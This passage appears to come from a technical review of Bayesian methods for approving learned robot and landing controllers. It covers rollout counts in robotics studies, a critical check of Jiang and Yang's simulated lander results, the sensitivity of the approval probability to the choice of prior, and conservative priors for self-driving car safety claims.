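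Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can put an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but says that in practice the bound is not low enough for systems such as avionics. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* notes that developers of the most critical software usually do not rigorously demonstrate that it meets its numerical requirement.

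After 3,000 rollouts without a failure, the flat prior gives a probability of only about three in a million that a controller meets a limit of one failure per billion rollouts. Claims of such high reliability therefore have to rest mostly on other evidence, such as an analysis of the design.

### How many rollouts robot studies run

Published robot studies usually run too few rollouts per task to approve a controller at 0.95, especially on real hardware. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of the 89 that tested on a real robot, 19 did not report the number of runs. Another 39 gave the number of runs behind each success rate. The median was 15 and the most common number was 10.

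Other recent work uses similar numbers of rollouts. *HAF-VLA* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, ran 10 real rollouts for each method and task. For one result of three successes in ten, it gives a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 60%. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) made 30 attempts at each physical task. The review *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes hardware tests ranging from 25 trials across five tasks to more than 600 episodes that compared controllers in pairs.

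For tests of these sizes, the binomial formula gives the strictest requirement that a controller could meet with a q of 0.95 if it never failed:

| Rollouts, none failed | Strictest requirement met |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.607 |
| 10 | 0.762 |
| 15 | 0.829 |
| 30 | 0.908 |
| 50 | 0.943 |
| 200 | 0.985 |
| 300 | 0.990 |

The TRI LBM Team's 50 hardware rollouts per task would thus fall just short of a 0.95 requirement even if all of them succeeded. Its 200 rollouts in simulation would meet the requirement with up to four failures.

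Most of these studies set out to compare controllers, not to approve one for deployment. The TRI LBM Team made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50% so that differences between controllers would show clearly. Small tests are imprecise even for comparisons. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs 10 episodes per task and warns that a success rate near 90% then has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task, which reduces the margin to about 6 points.

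A large total number of rollouts can also include only a small number for each controller or task. *Intercepting the Future* reports simulation results from 500 rollouts, with 100 for each of five separately trained controllers. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of how robot controllers represent actions, runs 300 simulated episodes per task on one benchmark, but on another it runs 500 per group of ten tasks, an average of 50 per task. *Memory Without Curation* pools results across tasks in its summary plots, so a good average can hide a task on which the controller often fails.

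Some rollout counts are small because real rollouts take a lot of robot time. Abuelsamen proposes a protocol for comparing two controllers on three tasks that would take 942 real rollouts, or about 16 hours at one a minute, not counting repairs and scoring. The survey also describes an automated test station, AutoEval, that completed about 850 episodes in 24 hours with three interventions. At that rate, the 298 failure-free rollouts needed for a requirement of 0.99 would take between eight and nine hours, and the 2,994 needed for 0.999 would take about three and a half days. Such tests are feasible for a robot arm that can reset its own workspace, but much harder when each rollout is a real landing or when a failure destroys the machine.

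## The test on simulated landing controllers

In May 2026, Jiang and Yang tested the posterior rule on twelve saved versions of a simulated landing controller. They compared its decisions with those of the rule that approves any controller whose observed success rate exceeds 0.95.

### The task and the controllers

The lander moves in two dimensions. Each rollout starts from a random height, speed and pitch angle. The actuators, sensor readings and outside disturbances also vary randomly. Jiang and Yang describe the task as a testbed for the approval method, not a faithful model of an aircraft. They do not name the simulator, though its leg-contact readings resemble those in Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*.

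Ten of the twelve controllers came from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method of reinforcement learning. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to improve a controller in small steps. The current controller collects a batch of experience, and the algorithm estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. It then makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. With the usual setting, changing an action's probability by more than 20% in one update adds nothing to the objective the algorithm maximizes. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random controller gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

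The other two controllers came from soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed to learn from less experience. PPO needs new data for each round of updates, while SAC also reuses old data. It maximises the expected total of

r + αH,

where r is the reward at each step, H is the entropy of the controller's choice of action (a measure of how random the choice is) and α sets how much randomness counts. Rewarding randomness keeps the controller exploring instead of settling early on one way of doing the task.

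Jiang and Yang saved a PPO controller after every million training steps, from 1 million to 10 million, and a SAC controller after 1 million and 2 million. They stopped SAC there because it was already landing successfully almost every time. They tested each saved controller, or checkpoint, separately on new rollouts, with the settings described earlier: a flat prior, a required success probability of 0.95, approval and rejection thresholds of 0.95 and 0.05, and between 30 and 100 rollouts.

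### Results

The posterior rule approved one controller, rejected nine and left two undecided:

| Controller | Success rate | Approval probability, q | Testing stopped at rollout | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-1M | 41.3% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-2M | 89.8% | 0.0123 | 32 | Reject |
| PPO-3M | 82.1% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-4M | 78.9% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-5M | 79.4% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
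| PPO-6M | 88.6% | 0.0046 | 31 | Reject |
| PPO-7M | 94.1% | 0.2415 | 100 | Undecided |
| PPO-8M | 87.2% | 0.0005 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-9M | 88.9% | 0.0046 | 31 | Reject |
| PPO-10M | 95.7% | 0.5729 | 100 | Undecided |
| SAC-1M | 88.0% | 0.0016 | 30 | Reject |
| SAC-2M | 99.0% | 0.9645 | 74 | Approve |

The observed-rate rule approves PPO-10M and SAC-2M and rejects the rest. The two rules disagree about approval only for PPO-10M. Neither approves PPO-7M, but the observed-rate rule rejects it, while the other rule requires more testing.

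PPO-10M illustrates the problem that Jiang and Yang set out to solve. Its observed success rate is only slightly above the required 0.95, and under the flat prior there is a 43% probability that its true success probability is below 0.95. The controller is therefore more likely than not to be good enough. But if its true success probability is 0.957, the posterior rule would typically need around 2,700 rollouts to approve it, and the limit is 100.

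The two rules agree on both SAC controllers. Both reject SAC-1M, which succeeded in 88% of its rollouts and had a q close to zero, and both approve SAC-2M. Jiang and Yang nevertheless argue, using SAC-1M as their example, that the SAC results show the same discrepancy and that it is therefore not specific to PPO.

They also describe the adequacy of a controller with a 90% success rate as substantially uncertain. But after 90 successes in 100 rollouts, q is 0.012, so under the flat prior the controller is almost certainly below the requirement. A low q can be strong evidence that a controller is inadequate. Adequacy is uncertain when q is well away from both 0 and 1, as it is for PPO-7M and PPO-10M.

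### Rewards and checkpoints

Jiang and Yang also plotted the total reward of individual rollouts against whether the landing was safe. Reward generally rose during training, but some rollouts with comparatively high rewards still ended in unsafe landings. The reward encouraged stable flight and a completed landing and penalised crashes, so a rollout could receive most of the reward and still fail to meet one of the touchdown limits.

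The success rate fell twice during training, from 89.8% at 2 million steps to 78.9% at 4 million, and from 94.1% at 7 million to 87.2% at 8 million. The second fall reduced q from 0.24 to 0.0005. Jiang and Yang attribute such swings to the sensitivity of q near the requirement, but the controller also changed between checkpoints. If each rate came from about 100 rollouts, the second fall is about 1.7 standard errors, which chance could plausibly produce. The first is about 2.2, which is harder to attribute to chance.

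Controllers can get worse with more training. According to *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many implementations return the final controller by default, although it is not guaranteed to be the best one from the training run. In the landing study, the last of the ten PPO checkpoints was the best, but the checkpoints at 8 and 9 million steps did worse than the one at 7 million.

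### How much testing the rule saved

The stopping points add up to 548 rollouts, compared with 1,200 if every controller had run the full 100. That is a saving of 54% by Jiang and Yang's measure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports savings of 25% to 35% from early-stopping tests that compare robot controllers.

The landing study's higher figure is largely due to the choice of controllers. Of the 652 rollouts saved, 626 came from early rejections and 26 from the one approval. Six of the nine rejections came at rollout 30, the earliest the rule allows a decision. PPO-1M failed more than half the time, so the first ten rollouts would probably have been enough to show that it was inadequate. A developer who tests only the most promising checkpoint would probably save far fewer rollouts.

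### Checking the tables

The values in the table match the binomial formula for q with whole numbers of successes in 100 rollouts: 94 for PPO-7M, 96 for PPO-10M and 99 for SAC-2M. The values for the rejected controllers also match. For example, 90 successes give the 0.0123 reported for PPO-2M, and 89 give the 0.0046 reported for both PPO-6M and PPO-9M.

But none of the ten PPO success rates, such as 95.7%, is a whole percentage, so they cannot have come from 100 rollouts. Jiang and Yang seem to have measured these rates on a different number of rollouts, rounded them to the nearest whole percentage, and calculated q as though each came from 100. This would not have changed any of the decisions. With 1,000 rollouts, for instance, q would be about 0.83 instead of 0.57 for PPO-10M and about 0.09 instead of 0.24 for PPO-7M, and both controllers would still be undecided.

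The success rates and the stopping points also cannot describe the same sets of rollouts. Under the stated rule, a controller rejected at rollout 32 must have failed exactly four times, a success rate of 87.5%, but the reported rate for PPO-2M is 89.8%. The values of q in the table therefore seem to be what a full 100 rollouts would give, even for controllers whose tests supposedly ended much earlier.

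A larger problem is that SAC-2M was approved at rollout 74, although a single test can end in approval only at rollout 58 or 92. If there had been no failures, the test would have ended in approval at rollout 58. With one failure by rollout 74, q is 0.894, which is too low for approval.

The reported stopping point of 74 could be an average over repeated tests. For a controller with a success probability of exactly 0.99, about 56% of tests would end in approval at rollout 58 and 23% in approval at rollout 92, while nearly all the rest would run to rollout 100. The average stopping point would be about 74.7, very close to 74.

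However, Jiang and Yang do not mention averaging, and the other rows do not fit it. If PPO-2M's success probability is 0.898, it has a 59% chance of getting past rollout 32, and its average stopping point would be above 40. PPO-10M's average would be below 100, because a controller with a success probability of 0.957 has about an 8% chance of winning approval by completing its first 58 rollouts without a failure. The SAC-2M figure may be an average while the others come from single tests, or it may be a mistake. The paper's statements on data and code are both "Not applicable", so readers cannot rerun the analysis to check.

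This makes the stopping points less reliable as evidence of how much testing the rule saves, but it does not affect the formula for q. The reported decisions also agree with the reported values of q.

### Checks the study left out

Jiang and Yang used only the flat prior, so the experiment doesn't show how much the decisions depend on the prior. SAC-2M, the only controller approved, would have been undecided with one more failure.

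Belzner and Gabor also did not check which of the decisions were right. This would have been fairly easy in a simple simulator. With 10,000 rollouts, the number they used for each plan, they could have measured PPO-10M's success probability to within about 0.4 percentage points, probably enough to settle whether it is above 0.95. Without that measurement, the study shows that the posterior rule was more cautious about PPO-10M than the observed-rate rule, but not that the caution was justified.

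A separate check would be to repeat the whole test many times and count the wrong approvals. Jiang and Yang had already done this for factory processes, drawing 10,000 simulated samples for every combination of true capability and sample size. Checking the landing rule this way would not require a lander. A program could generate successes and failures with a known success probability just below 0.95, apply the rule, and record how often it approves. Unlike the landing study, *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a method for deciding whether to deploy learned controllers in industrial processes, includes bounds on wrong approvals that hold for a limited number of tests.

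The result of such a check depends on what the predictions are compared with. In another manufacturing paper, *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, Jiang and Yang (2026) simulated 320 processes and drew 250 further samples from each. They compared the predicted risk that a process was inadequate with the share of those samples in which its estimated capability fell below the requirement. The average gap was 0.041 for a standard statistical formula and 0.018 after a learned correction.

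But that share is a long-run frequency, not the probability that the process is inadequate. To check deployment risk in the landing study, Jiang and Yang would have to compare it with how often controllers with similar test results had a true success probability below 0.95.

The study also has no deployment outcomes to compare with any of the twelve values of q, because all training and test rollouts took place in the simulator.

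## How the choice of prior changes the approval probability

The approval probability depends on both the prior and the test results. A good controller fails rarely, so a short test produces few failures. Two reasonable priors can then lead to different decisions.

### The uniform prior is not neutral about approval

Under a uniform (flat) prior, a controller has a 5% chance of meeting a 0.95 requirement before any data are collected, because 5% of the range from 0 to 1 lies above 0.95. For a 0.99 requirement, the chance is 1%.

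Bayes' rule in terms of odds shows how much evidence it takes to overcome this start:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

The odds are the probability that the controller meets the requirement divided by the probability that it does not. The Bayes factor is the probability of the test results if the controller meets the requirement divided by their probability if it does not. Each of these two probabilities is an average over the values of p on that side of the requirement, weighted by the prior. Under the uniform prior, the odds start at 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. An approval threshold of 0.95 requires odds of 19 to 1, so the Bayes factor, which multiplies the starting odds, must reach 19 × 19 = 361. If the odds started at even, a Bayes factor of 19 would be enough.

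A Beta(13.5, 1) prior gives roughly even odds of meeting a 0.95 requirement but only a 13% chance of meeting a 0.99 requirement, so it is not neutral about the stricter requirement.

Statisticians have proposed several priors for people who know little about p. *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) gives the usual justifications for two of them. The uniform prior has the largest entropy of any continuous distribution between 0 and 1, so it is as spread out as possible. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), comes from the Fisher information, a measure of how much information one rollout provides about p. Its density rises steeply near 0 and 1.

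*Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) explains that each of these priors is flat on some scale. The uniform prior is flat in p, the Jeffreys prior in arcsin(2p − 1), and a third, the Haldane prior, in the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The Haldane prior is the limit of Beta(a, a) as a goes to zero. It would be useless for approval, because a single success would push q to 1.

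### The same record under different priors

The table shows how many rollouts different priors need to reach a q of 0.95 when the requirement is also 0.95:

| Prior | Chance of meeting 0.95 before testing | Rollouts needed, no failures | Rollouts needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 2) | 0.25% | 91 | 122 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 5% | 58 | 92 |
| Beta(3, 1) | 14% | 56 | 90 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 14% | 38 | 77 |
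| Beta(19, 1) | 62% | 40 | 74 |

Beta(1, 2) adds one imagined failure to the uniform prior, which lengthens a failure-free test by 33 rollouts. Beta(19, 1) instead adds 18 imagined successes, which shortens the test by 18 rollouts. Beta(3, 1) comes from a published reliability study. *Bayesian Statistics* (2024) cites that study but notes that such studies do not choose these parameters consistently.

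Approval requires two fewer failure-free rollouts under the Jeffreys prior than under Beta(19, 1), even though the Jeffreys prior gives a much lower initial probability that the controller is good enough. The reason is that the same successes are stronger evidence under the Jeffreys prior. After 38 consecutive successes, the Bayes factor is about 119 under the Jeffreys prior and 11 under Beta(19, 1).

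The difference comes from how each prior distributes probability above and below the 0.95 requirement. The Jeffreys prior is concentrated near p = 1, so 44% of its probability above 0.95 belongs to controllers that succeed at least 99% of the time, compared with 28% for Beta(19, 1). Under Beta(19, 1), an inadequate controller is probably only slightly inadequate, because 64% of the probability below 0.95 is between 0.90 and 0.95, where long runs of successes are fairly common. Under the Jeffreys prior the figure is 7%, and most inadequate controllers are so poor that a few dozen rollouts would expose them. A single failure removes the concentration near p = 1, and approval then requires more rollouts under the Jeffreys prior than under Beta(19, 1).

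Some statisticians want a prior that favours values near 1 even more strongly. In *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, written after the Boeing 737 Max accidents, Singpurwalla and Lai (2020) asked when a long run of successes justifies certifying a system. With a uniform prior, n successes in a row give a probability of only (n + 1)/(N + 1) that all N trials in a larger set would succeed. However large n is, this probability is close to zero when N is much larger. Singpurwalla and Lai expect experimental scientists to find that hard to accept. One alternative they consider is Beta(1, 0.1), whose density is infinite at p = 1.

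For a 0.95 requirement, Beta(1, 0.1) gives the controller a 74% chance of meeting the requirement before any trials, and q reaches 0.95 after only 11 successes. A controller with a p of 0.90 has a 31% chance of succeeding 11 times in a row. Singpurwalla and Lai consider Beta(1, 0.1) suitable for certification only when the number of trials is large. Their objection to the uniform prior also concerns a claim of perfection, but the requirement here is only 0.95.

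### When the data outweigh the prior

If a controller's p is clearly above or below the requirement, different priors will lead to the same decision after enough rollouts, provided none of them rules out the true value. After 970 successes in 1,000 rollouts, every prior in the table gives q above 0.99.

How soon this happens depends mainly on the number of failures, f, because the update adds the prior's b to f. Changing b from 0.5 to 2 hardly matters when f is 30, but it more than doubles the length of the test when f is zero.

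A stricter requirement does not reduce this dependence, even though passing then takes thousands of rollouts instead of dozens. For a requirement of 0.999, a failure-free test takes about 1,920 rollouts under the Jeffreys prior, 2,994 under the uniform prior and 4,740 under Beta(1, 2). These are in nearly the same proportions as the 38, 58 and 91 rollouts needed at the lower requirement.

Priors that give similar results on other kinds of data may not do so here. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) found little difference between results under the uniform and Jeffreys priors, but its data included counts such as 44 out of 100, with plenty of both outcomes.

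### The uniform prior in robot studies

Robotics researchers generally use the uniform prior to describe uncertainty. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' guide to evaluating robots uses it in an example where one controller succeeded at a pancake task in 15 of 18 attempts. The TRI LBM Team followed an earlier recommendation to use it, and *WarmPrior* uses it too, citing the team.

The choice of prior makes little difference for this purpose. After 15 successes in 18 rollouts, the posterior mean is 0.80 under the uniform prior and 0.82 under the Jeffreys prior, a gap much smaller than the posterior standard deviation of about 0.09 under either prior. The TRI LBM Team uses separate hypothesis tests, rather than these posteriors, to decide which controller is better.

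Jiang and Yang use the same prior to make a decision, and suggest it for cases without strong prior information. Their rule is cautious near the requirement, which they attribute to the limited number of rollouts, but some of the caution comes from the prior's 5% starting point. With the Beta(19, 1) prior, the same 96 successes in 100 would raise PPO-10M's q from 0.57 to 0.72.

### Using earlier results

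A tester who wants to start from a prior like Beta(19, 1) needs evidence for it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest getting this evidence from simulations, checks on a vehicle's safety subsystems and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. Earlier versions of the controller are another possible source.

The simplest method is to count the earlier rollouts as though they belonged to the new test, but this assumes that p has not changed. Jiang and Yang approved only one controller, SAC-2M. Its earlier version, SAC-1M, succeeded in 88% of its rollouts. If 88 successes and 12 failures were counted in full, SAC-2M's q would fall from 0.96 to 0.13. But SAC-2M had a million more training steps, which were meant to change p.

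A tester can instead give earlier results less weight. The power prior, which Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) review in *From priors to performance*, raises the probability of the earlier data to a power w between 0 and 1. For s₀ earlier successes and f₀ earlier failures, this gives the prior

Beta(a + ws₀, b + wf₀).

The weight w sets how much each earlier rollout counts relative to a new one, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted equally), so n₀ earlier rollouts count as about wn₀ new ones. Using SAC-1M's results with w = 0.1 would give SAC-2M a q of about 0.90, which is still too low for approval.

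Simulated results usually push q in the other direction. Suppose a controller succeeds in all 200 simulated rollouts, after which the tester runs it 20 times on real hardware. The table shows q for a 0.95 requirement, starting from the uniform prior:

| Weight of simulated results | Before real rollouts | After 20 real successes | After 17 real successes and 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.99997 | 0.99999 | 0.996 |
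| One tenth | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

If the prior counts the simulated results at full weight, the tester would approve the controller before its first real rollout, and would still approve it after five failures in 20 real rollouts. At one-tenth weight, three failures in 20 would leave the decision open. Without the simulated results, the tester would reject the controller after three failures in 20, if the rule allowed a decision that early.

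### How much to discount

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that best predicts the new data. For results that are either successes or failures, the best number of earlier rollouts to borrow, E, satisfies

1/E = 1/n₀ + 2D.

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the success probability in the earlier data is from that in the new data. If the two are equal, D is zero and the earlier data should count in full. Otherwise E cannot exceed 1/(2D), however many earlier rollouts there are.

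If p is 0.99 in simulation and 0.95 in reality, D is about 0.025 and the cap is about 20 rollouts, so even a million simulated rollouts would be worth about 20 real ones. For 200 simulated rollouts, E is about 18, so a weight of one tenth would be nearly right. If the simulator's p were 0.96 instead, the cap would rise to about 440. Reznik also shows that using a large, mismatched source at full weight is far worse than ignoring it, while doubling the best weight does little harm, so a rough estimate of the mismatch is enough.

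However, even a rough estimate requires some idea of the real success probability, which the test is meant to measure. Reznik's formula is also designed to give good predictions rather than correct approvals. If the simulator is too optimistic, discounting its results reduces the error in q but doesn't change its direction.

### Mixing an informative prior with a vague one

Another safeguard is to let the new results determine how much the earlier ones count. A robust mixture prior combines an informative part based on the earlier data with a vague part that doesn't use them. Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards whichever part better predicted the new results. *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (2026) uses a uniform vague part for response rates in clinical trials and gives each part a starting weight of 50%. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies*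 (2026) interprets the starting weight of the vague part as the degree of scepticism about the earlier data.

In the hardware example, the informative part is Beta(201, 1). The uniform part gives about 80 times as much probability to 17 successes and 3 failures, so the weight on the simulated results falls from 50% to about 1%. The approval probability is then 0.03, close to the 0.02 the tester would get without simulation.

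The mixture offers less protection when the real test is short and nothing fails. With no failures, q reaches 0.95 after only ten real rollouts, and a controller with a p of 0.90 completes ten without a failure about 35% of the time. A minimum number of real rollouts, such as Jiang and Yang's 30, would reduce this risk.

The choice of the vague part also matters. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) warns that a very spread-out vague part can leave a high weight on the informative one. That study deals with normally distributed measurements, but something similar happens with rollouts. Replacing the uniform part with Beta(9, 1) raises q from 0.53 to 0.68 before testing, but lowers it from 0.95 to 0.87 after ten successes. Beta(9, 1) predicts a run of successes much better than the uniform prior does, so the run shifts less weight to the simulated results. *On the interplay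 between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) therefore recommends choosing the starting weight and the vague part together.

One can also measure the simulator's error directly. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) treats simulated outcomes as predictions of real ones and uses a small number of real trials to correct them. It argues that simulation alone cannot support rigorous conclusions about real performance because of the gap between simulation and reality, even though simulated and real performance often correlate well across tasks.

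### Arguments for and against a stated prior

Supporters of stated priors point out that other people can inspect these assumptions. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, notes that conventional trials also depend on prior beliefs, because planners must guess the effect size before choosing the number of patients. Bayesian analysts write such beliefs down as a distribution, so critics can dispute them and recalculate the result. An engineer who objects to Beta(19, 1) can replace it and see within seconds whether the decision changes.

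Zhao and colleagues object that a complete prior specifies more than anyone believes. An assessor may be able to defend a single statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Turning this into a Beta distribution, usually chosen because the formula is convenient, adds a precise probability for every other range of failure rates. They consider this harmless when the data outweigh the prior, but dangerous when there are few or no failures.

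For example, an engineer may think that a controller has an even chance of meeting a 0.95 requirement and have no further opinion about p. Beta(13.5, 1) and Beta(1, 0.23) both fit that belief. Approval requires 45 failure-free rollouts under the first prior but only 22 under the second, even though the engineer's belief gives no reason to prefer either.

Zhao and colleagues instead use the least favourable prior that fits the stated belief. In the examples with few failures in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), this requires roughly ten times as many tests as a Beta prior.

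The objection is strongest when a tester reports only one prior. Repeating the calculation with several priors would show how much the result depends on the added assumptions, though a few Beta distributions cannot represent every prior that is consistent with a given belief.

### What to report

A report should give the prior's parameters, the evidence for them and the probability of meeting the requirement that they imply before testing. Many readers will not realise that "uniform" means 5%. It should then give q under several priors. For two of Jiang and Yang's controllers, with 99 and 96 successes in 100 rollouts, the results are:

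| Prior | SAC-2M | PPO-10M |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 2) | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Uniform | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Jeffreys | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Beta(19, 1) | 0.98 | 0.72 |

PPO-10M's q varies more across the four priors than SAC-2M's, but PPO-10M remains undecided under all of them. For SAC-2M, the Beta(1, 2) prior changes the decision from approval to more testing.

The report should also identify the prior that would reverse the decision. One way is to keep the prior flat on each side of 0.95 and vary only the total prior probability above it. SAC-2M's results have a Bayes factor of about 516, so it is approved if that prior probability is at least 3.6%. PPO-10M's Bayes factor is about 25, so it would need at least 43%. Readers can then judge whether they would have accepted those prior probabilities before the test.

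When the prior includes earlier results, the equivalent figure is the smallest weight on those results that leads to approval. After 200 simulated successes and 20 real ones, each simulated success must count for at least 0.19 of a real one. An engineer who thinks it counts for only 0.1 should keep testing.

Testers should choose the main prior and the alternatives before they see any results. Otherwise, they could search for a prior that gives the answer they want. Drug regulators have similar concerns. According to Ji, the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies in its draft guidance of January 2026 to justify in advance any borrowing from earlier data.

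## Using the least favourable prior that the evidence allows

In conservative Bayesian inference, the tester states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the lowest approval probability that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. These priors can have any shape that fits the beliefs, whereas reporting q under several Beta priors leaves out all non-Beta priors. If the lowest probability reaches the approval threshold, the tester does not have to defend a particular prior shape.

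The method dates from 2011, and its early versions dealt with conventional software, such as nuclear protection systems, that had passed all its tests. Strigini, Zhao, Salako and colleagues have since applied it to self-driving cars. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the problem the method addresses, which is the difficulty of obtaining a prior that captures "all, and only all" of an assessor's beliefs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to correlated tests, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends it to changed operating conditions.

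### The worst prior when no rollout fails

Work in this field usually counts failures, so let x = 1 − p be the controller's failure probability. A required success probability of 0.95 then becomes an upper limit on x, b = 1 − p₀ = 0.05. Zhao and colleagues suppose that an assessor can defend one statement:

P(x ≤ ε) = θ.

Here ε is the engineering goal, the failure probability that the developers aimed for, and θ is the assessor's confidence before the test that they achieved it. An assessor who is 90% sure that a controller fails at most once in 100 runs has ε = 0.01 and θ = 0.9. These two numbers don't specify how the 90% is spread below 0.01 or how the other 10% is spread above it.

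Suppose the controller then succeeds in all n rollouts. A controller with failure probability x does this with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. The least favourable prior makes such a record as unlikely as possible for adequate controllers and as likely as possible for inadequate ones. It can be built in three steps:

1. The probability θ must lie at or below ε. Within that range, a clean record is least likely at ε itself, so all of θ goes there and contributes θ(1 − ε)ⁿ.
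2. The remaining 1 − θ can lie anywhere above ε. Any part of it between ε and b would count in the controller's favour, so all of it goes above b.
3. Above b, a clean record is most likely immediately next to b, so this part contributes (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ in the limit.

The lowest approval probability is therefore

q = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

This is the zero-failure case of a theorem for any number of failures, proved in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019).

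In terms of odds, the controller starts at θ to 1 − θ, and each success multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/(1 − b). With ε = 0.01 and b = 0.05, that factor is only 1.042. An approval threshold of 0.95 requires odds of 19 to 1. An engineer with θ = 0.9 starts at 9 to 1 and gets there after 19 successes. Solving the formula for n gives these numbers of failure-free rollouts:

| Engineering goal, ε | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.1 |
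|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15 | 59 | 103 |
| 0.01 | 19 | 72 | 125 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 95 | 166 |
| 0.04 | 72 | 282 | 492 |

The uniform prior requires 58 rollouts for the same claim. With ε = 0.01, the least favourable prior requires more than 58 only if θ is below about 0.63. An engineer with good grounds for confidence can therefore be conservative about the shape of the prior and still run a shorter test.

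### Why a claim cannot be stronger than the belief behind it

The table stops at ε = 0.04 because the numbers grow without limit as ε approaches b. At ε = b, the two points of the worst prior practically coincide. Successes are then equally likely at both, so q stays at θ however long the test runs.

This is a problem for the engineer in the earlier example, who gave a controller an even chance of meeting a 0.95 requirement and had no further opinion. Both Beta priors that fitted this belief could lead to approval, but under the least favourable prior q never rises above 0.5. To get q above 0.5, the engineer needs some prior confidence that the controller meets a level stricter than the requirement.

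If b is smaller than ε, the lowest q is zero. For example, an engineer who is 90% sure that x is at most 0.01 may want to claim that it is at most 0.005. All of that 90% could lie between 0.005 and 0.01, which would make the prior probability of the claim zero. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so no number of successes would help.

Most people would find a million successes convincing, but Zhao and colleagues reply that the method's result simply follows from the limited belief it was given, and that evidence for a tighter limit can be added as a further belief. If the same engineer also has just 1% confidence that x is at most 0.001, about 1,850 failure-free rollouts are enough to bring the lowest q for the 0.005 claim to 0.95.

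### How many miles without a fatality

Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to self-driving cars by treating each mile as a trial that ends with or without a fatality. They compare their results with a widely cited 2016 study by the RAND Corporation, which used a conventional significance test. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and the RAND study found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher.

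For the conservative calculation, Zhao and colleagues assume that the developers aimed for cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure that they succeeded needs 69 million fatality-free miles to make the same claim, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. By the same formula, an assessor with even odds would need about 273 million, almost the RAND figure.

The two kinds of 95% confidence differ because a significance test does not give the probability that the fleet is safe enough. The shorter test also relies heavily on whatever justified the 90%.

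### When some rollouts fail

With k failures in n rollouts, the worst prior still has two points, x₁ and x₃, and the lowest approval probability is

q = θx₁ᵏ(1 − x₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [θx₁ᵏ(1 − x₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − θ)x₃ᵏ(1 − x₃)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

The point x₃ is the value at or above b that makes the results most likely. This is b itself unless the observed failure rate is higher than b. The point x₁ is whichever end of the range from ℓ to ε makes the results less likely, where ℓ is the smallest failure probability the assessor considers possible. For cars, Zhao and colleagues set ℓ at one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

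They calculate the miles needed for 95% confidence in two cases with fatalities:

| Method | 43 fatalities, limit of 8.72 per billion miles | 1 fatality, limit of 4.12 per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional test | 4.97 billion | 0.243 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.33 billion | 0.948 billion |
| Uniform prior | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Least favourable prior, θ = 0.9 | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

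The first row is not directly comparable with the others. Its figures match the distance needed to show that a car with the stated fatality rate is safer than a human driver, which is easier than showing that its rate is below the stated limit. The three Bayesian rows can be fairly compared with each other, and among them the least favourable prior requires three to twelve times as many miles as the others.

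The increase comes mostly from ℓ. With no failures, θ is at ε under the worst prior. After a failure, θ can be as low as ℓ, where a failure would be extremely unlikely, so the failure is strong evidence that the car is one of the bad ones. In the earlier example with θ = 0.9, a single fatality would raise the total from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion.

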